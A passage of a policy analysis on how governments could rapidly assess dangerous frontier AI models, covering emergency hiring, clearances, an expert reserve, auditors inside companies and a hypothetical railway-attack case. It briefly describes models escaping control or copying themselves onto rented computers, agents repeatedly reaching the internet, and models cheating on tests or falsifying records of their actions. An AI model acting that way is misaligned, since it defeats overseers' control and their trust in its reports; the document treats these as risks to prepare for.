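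Four of the five questions lacked a good answer in the Fable case. Amazon's warning came through a chief executive's phone call instead of a known reporting channel. Anthropic could not examine the government's evidence, and there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. The Commerce Department claimed the authority to restrict the models, though a legal researcher told Fortune that its position was very shaky. No rule established who had to assess the danger before the department acted. Money was not an obvious obstacle, since several agencies found staff for weeks of meetings.

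In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff received the signal weeks before anyone who understood it had the authority to stop the tests. Each company held half of the evidence, and they compared it only after the victim had gone public. No outside body used a mandate to open its own inquiry or set its scope. Funding was also improvised. METR accepted no payment, and its team relied on roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the data. Methods were the smallest problem, since both companies could reconstruct the attack once they knew where to look.

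## Proposals for a standing AI assessment network

Researchers had proposed better reporting channels and access to evidence before the Fable 5 and Hugging Face cases showed the need for them. Most of the proposals concern the United States, which has the largest developers but few government employees who can judge their models.

### Where the experts work

*Building AI surge capacity*, a 2025 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveys who could help in an AI emergency. Most of them work outside government. The frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the Commerce Department's AI centre had just over 20 staff when the study appeared. The national laboratories and the NSA have more than the centre, but the NSA does not disclose how many.

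An emergency may also call for an unusual mix of skills. People interviewed for the study said that experts in both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, are extremely rare. Two specialists can cover both fields together, but they need a shared technical language, which usually takes longer to develop than a crisis lasts.

Company researchers know the newest systems best, but the top ones earn millions of dollars a year, far above any federal salary. University researchers are less likely to hold company shares, but they are scattered and not used to emergencies. Staff at federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND may be the easiest to bring in, because they already work with the government and many hold security clearances. According to the study, there are probably too few of them to do the job alone.

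### How the US government hires in a hurry

Ordinary federal recruitment involves public notices and a formal ranking of candidates. The study picks out three quicker routes.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, research centres and non-profit groups | Employer and agency agree on a split | Excludes all for-profit companies and independent researchers |
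| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the person waives pay | May not do the work of regular staff |
| "Schedule A" special appointment | Usually anyone | The agency, on the federal pay scale | Some appointments last only 30 to 130 days a year |

None of these options suits a researcher at a frontier company well. The loan scheme would let the employer keep paying the researcher's salary, but companies aren't eligible. A consultant can come from a company but can't simply join an agency's overworked testers, because consultants can't do the testers' regular work. Schedule A has fewer limits on the work, but it often means a large pay cut.

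Even these routes usually take three to six months, and new staff then wait a few more weeks for building passes, computers and access to files.

Clearances can take longer still. Even a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest ones are slower, partly because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. People who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. Some agencies hardly tolerate past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years.

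Conflict-of-interest rules are a separate barrier. Federal criminal law forbids government employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which can create a conflict even before the staff are allowed to sell them. Someone serving for two weeks is unlikely to give up their shares first.

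An agency can ease some of the rules by designating a recruit a special government employee, a status for people who expect to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The recruit may keep their normal salary, but the criminal prohibition still applies, so the agency must grant a waiver or keep the recruit out of certain decisions.

These conflict rules mostly don't apply to contractors. An agency that signs a general contract with several suppliers in advance can later order work from them within weeks, or a month or two at most. Without such a contract, choosing a supplier can take up to two years. Contractors may advise but not decide, so the agency needs enough experts of its own to judge the advice. A centre with about 20 staff could supervise only a few teams.

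### A reserve of cleared experts

The study's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government only when it called them. An agency would complete their hiring, clearance and ethics checks in advance. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, alongside AI conferences that many of them already attend. The study also recommends smaller steps, such as an inventory of the AI experts each agency already employs and recruiters who understand the field. According to the study, none of these smaller steps is likely to be enough alone.

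The idea has support from several political directions. The White House told officials in June 2026 to start setting up a reserve. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write one into the annual defence bill, so that it would have its own budget and outlast the administration. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, proposes a part-time "Tech Force Reserve".

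It is less clear who should run the network. The White House has prestige but changes priorities with each president. The Department of Energy has scientists and laboratories, but emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security does handle emergencies, but several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to join a programme there.

Many of the best-qualified reservists would work for the companies whose models they would judge. Excluding only the developer's own staff would still leave conflicts of interest, because a rival gains when the government delays a competitor's release. Suppose a reserve has 40 members, with six from each of four developers and 16 from elsewhere. Excluding one developer's staff would leave 34 people, but excluding all four developers' staff would leave only 16, an average of two for each of the study's eight kinds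 of AI security work.

The government could let company staff explain the technology while people with no stake in the result write the judgement. Their judgement would draw on less expertise, but they could still question those who know the model best. Some members of WHO's variant panel and some of the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers also had ties to the work they assessed, but outsiders could check their conclusions against public genomes and published mathematics. Few people can check conclusions about an unreleased model.

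Secrecy also excludes good assessors who aren't US citizens, because only citizens can get a clearance. The study notes that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Many will have become citizens, but the rule probably still excludes a large number. Agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access. They can also split the work, since testing whether a model can do something dangerous often requires no government secrets, while judging which foreign group might exploit it usually does.

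### A larger centre and auditors inside companies

A reserve needs a permanent body to call it up and keep testing models between emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the Commerce Department's centre. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

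The enlarged centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. Even the lowest annual figure is nearly seven times the centre's present budget.

Part of the setup money would go towards secure computers. Some tests require a model's weights, and any agency that holds a copy becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the processors would need stronger protection than existing data centres provide, and under the memo's timetable construction would start only after a year. The memo leaves open whether the centre needs legal power to demand access to models. Without that power, even a well-funded centre would depend on developers to offer access.

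*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how a warning would reach such a body. It works through several hypothetical emergencies, including one in which a model that speeds up AI research escapes control. Company employees would be among the first to see the signs but might not know whom to tell. An official who was told might not recognise the danger or know whom to alert next. Federal rules at the time did not require companies to report dangerous capabilities they noticed outside formal safety tests.

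Proposals include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI threats and an emergency office that would forecast AI capabilities, write plans and alert the president's advisers. Another proposal would place auditors inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. The auditors would attend staff meetings, interview employees regularly and see security records.

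An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why agents kept reaching the internet. Access to the records alone would not have been enough, though, because OpenAI's own responders had them and still took weeks to see the pattern. Few people can do this work, and placing three auditors at each of six developers would also take 18 of them, nearly as many as the Commerce Department's whole centre had in 2025.

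Permanent bodies can also weaken between emergencies. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and several had left within about a year. In March 2025 the department disbanded its AI safety board. A body may also survive but lose its credibility. Wilkinson and colleagues found that disputes over experts' standing helped prevent international cooperation on COVID-19, so a politicised centre might not be believed even when it is right.

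The Federation of American Scientists would protect its proposed centre with a five-year authorisation from Congress and an independent review after three years. These measures would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still withhold money and a president could ignore the director. Routine work that other people depend on is probably a better safeguard, as it has been for the influenza laboratories. A centre that tested every major model would stay in practice, and the companies and agencies that relied on its results would notice if it stopped.

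### If-then plans and direct lines

Mengesha argues that preparedness goes unfunded because the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. As a made-up example, suppose that a company can keep a response team on standby for $10 million a year, and that the team prevents $20 million of harm that would have fallen equally on five companies. Together the five gain $10 million after the cost of the team. But the company that pays avoids only $4 million of its own losses and ends up $6 million worse off, so each of the five waits for another to pay. Companies also prefer vague commitments because these give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

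He proposes a register of if-then plans. An independent panel with regularly changing members would choose a set of scenarios, and a public authority would keep the list. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The scenarios could be shared widely, with access to the plans limited to a few people.

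Reviewers would then look for gaps. For example, a model might copy itself onto rented computers. The cloud provider might plan to wait for a government order, while the government has planned on the provider cutting the model off immediately. In a real emergency, the model would keep running while each side waited for the other. Reviewers who read the two plans together could find the mismatch in an afternoon.

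Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, and that industry might lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. He suggests holding regular exercises and rewarding good plans with, for example, access to public computing or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when promised. Someone would still have to establish that the time to act had come, so the register would depend on assessors whom both sides accept.

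Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on direct contact between technical experts. They cite the response to WannaCry, which showed that such contacts can work outside ordinary diplomacy. They want governments to give national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. The institutes' international network could then host rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. Rivals would need something more limited, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. American and Chinese scientists already meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so some of them would know whom to contact in an emergency.

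Plans and phone calls work better when there are agreed terms for how serious an event is, and AI has few such terms. Mengesha points out that AI's harms often lack clear boundaries. For example, psychological damage may build up slowly, and a model may copy itself out of a company's computers without becoming any more capable. He also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for disaster. By exchanging plans, companies would learn how others will behave, but they still would not know how close the danger is.

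Rough categories may be enough to begin. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Chinese guidelines of September 2025 sort security incidents at generative AI services into ten types and four severity levels. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have separately proposed "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can block a model's release. The lines apply to what a model can do, so assessors could use them before any incident occurs. WHO's experience with Omicron suggests that experts can use imperfect categories well if the rules leave them some discretion.

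### An illustration: a report on a Monday

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells the US government on a Monday morning that its unreleased model has unexpectedly taken control of a simulated railway signalling system. The company plans to release the model in a week. Officials must decide whether to ask for a delay and whom to warn.

Suppose first that the government has a roster of cleared experts, agreed access to the model and written criteria for calling up the roster. On Monday the company calls a duty officer and sends the test setup, results and release date, as its agreement with the government requires. The criteria include a model's first success against simulated industrial equipment, so the officer can call up the roster without asking permission. By evening she has two AI testers and two signalling engineers. Another expert on the roster works for the company, so he answers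 questions but takes no part in the judgement.

On Tuesday the testers log in through a connection that both sides tried out in a spring exercise. They run the simulated attack ten times, with the same computing limit the government used for earlier models. The new model succeeds four times, while earlier models failed in all 30 attempts.

On Wednesday the engineers read the records of the four successes. In one, the model exploited a mistake in the simulation. In the other three, it used a real weakness in one make of controller. If the old and new models were equally capable, there would be only about a 1.2% chance that all three genuine successes came from the new model's ten runs. The improvement is therefore probably real.

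On Thursday the group rates the danger at the third of four levels, with moderate confidence. It notes that nobody knows whether the attack would work on a railway whose staff were watching for intruders. CISA privately warns the controller's manufacturer.

On Friday the government sends its first assessment to the developer and the rail operators. The developer follows its if-then plan and postpones the release, and the operators restrict remote access to the affected controllers. The group will revise its assessment in two weeks.

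Without that preparation, the company emails an official on Monday because one of its lawyers happens to know him. He spends Tuesday finding out which agency should take charge, while lawyers negotiate a confidentiality agreement. On Wednesday officials list experts from memory. The best tester they can think of is not a citizen, the second-best owns shares in the developer, and none of them knows a signalling engineer.

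On Thursday the company presents its own results. Officials cannot tell whether four successes in ten is unusual, because nobody has run earlier models on the same test. Nobody in the room notices the mistake in the simulation. On Friday officials must either let the release go ahead or try to stop it, based on the company's summary.

Officials might decide quickly even without a standing network, as the government did when it forced Fable 5 offline. Preparation may therefore help less by speeding up decisions than by giving officials evidence that other experts can check.

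The illustration also makes preparation look somewhat better than it is. Unprepared officials could ask Britain's AI Security Institute for help instead of waiting for a new recruit, or the developer could invite a non-profit group. OpenAI had outside investigators in its offices eight days after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A roster might therefore save a week or two, and only if its members responded when called. It would save no time if the company said nothing on Monday, which is the best argument for auditors.

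Automated evaluation could speed up assessment in both scenarios. Software could run the tests overnight, and AI tools could read the records much faster than people, as they did for Hugging Face. A government might then need fewer testers on its roster.

But models sometimes cheat on tests or falsify records of what they did, as Britain's institute and the Hugging Face investigators found. Mengesha also cites research by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated tests can miss how a danger develops in the real world. In the railway case, the engineers noticed the mistake in the simulation because they knew how real signals work, and a reserve that recruited only AI researchers would have had no such engineers to call.
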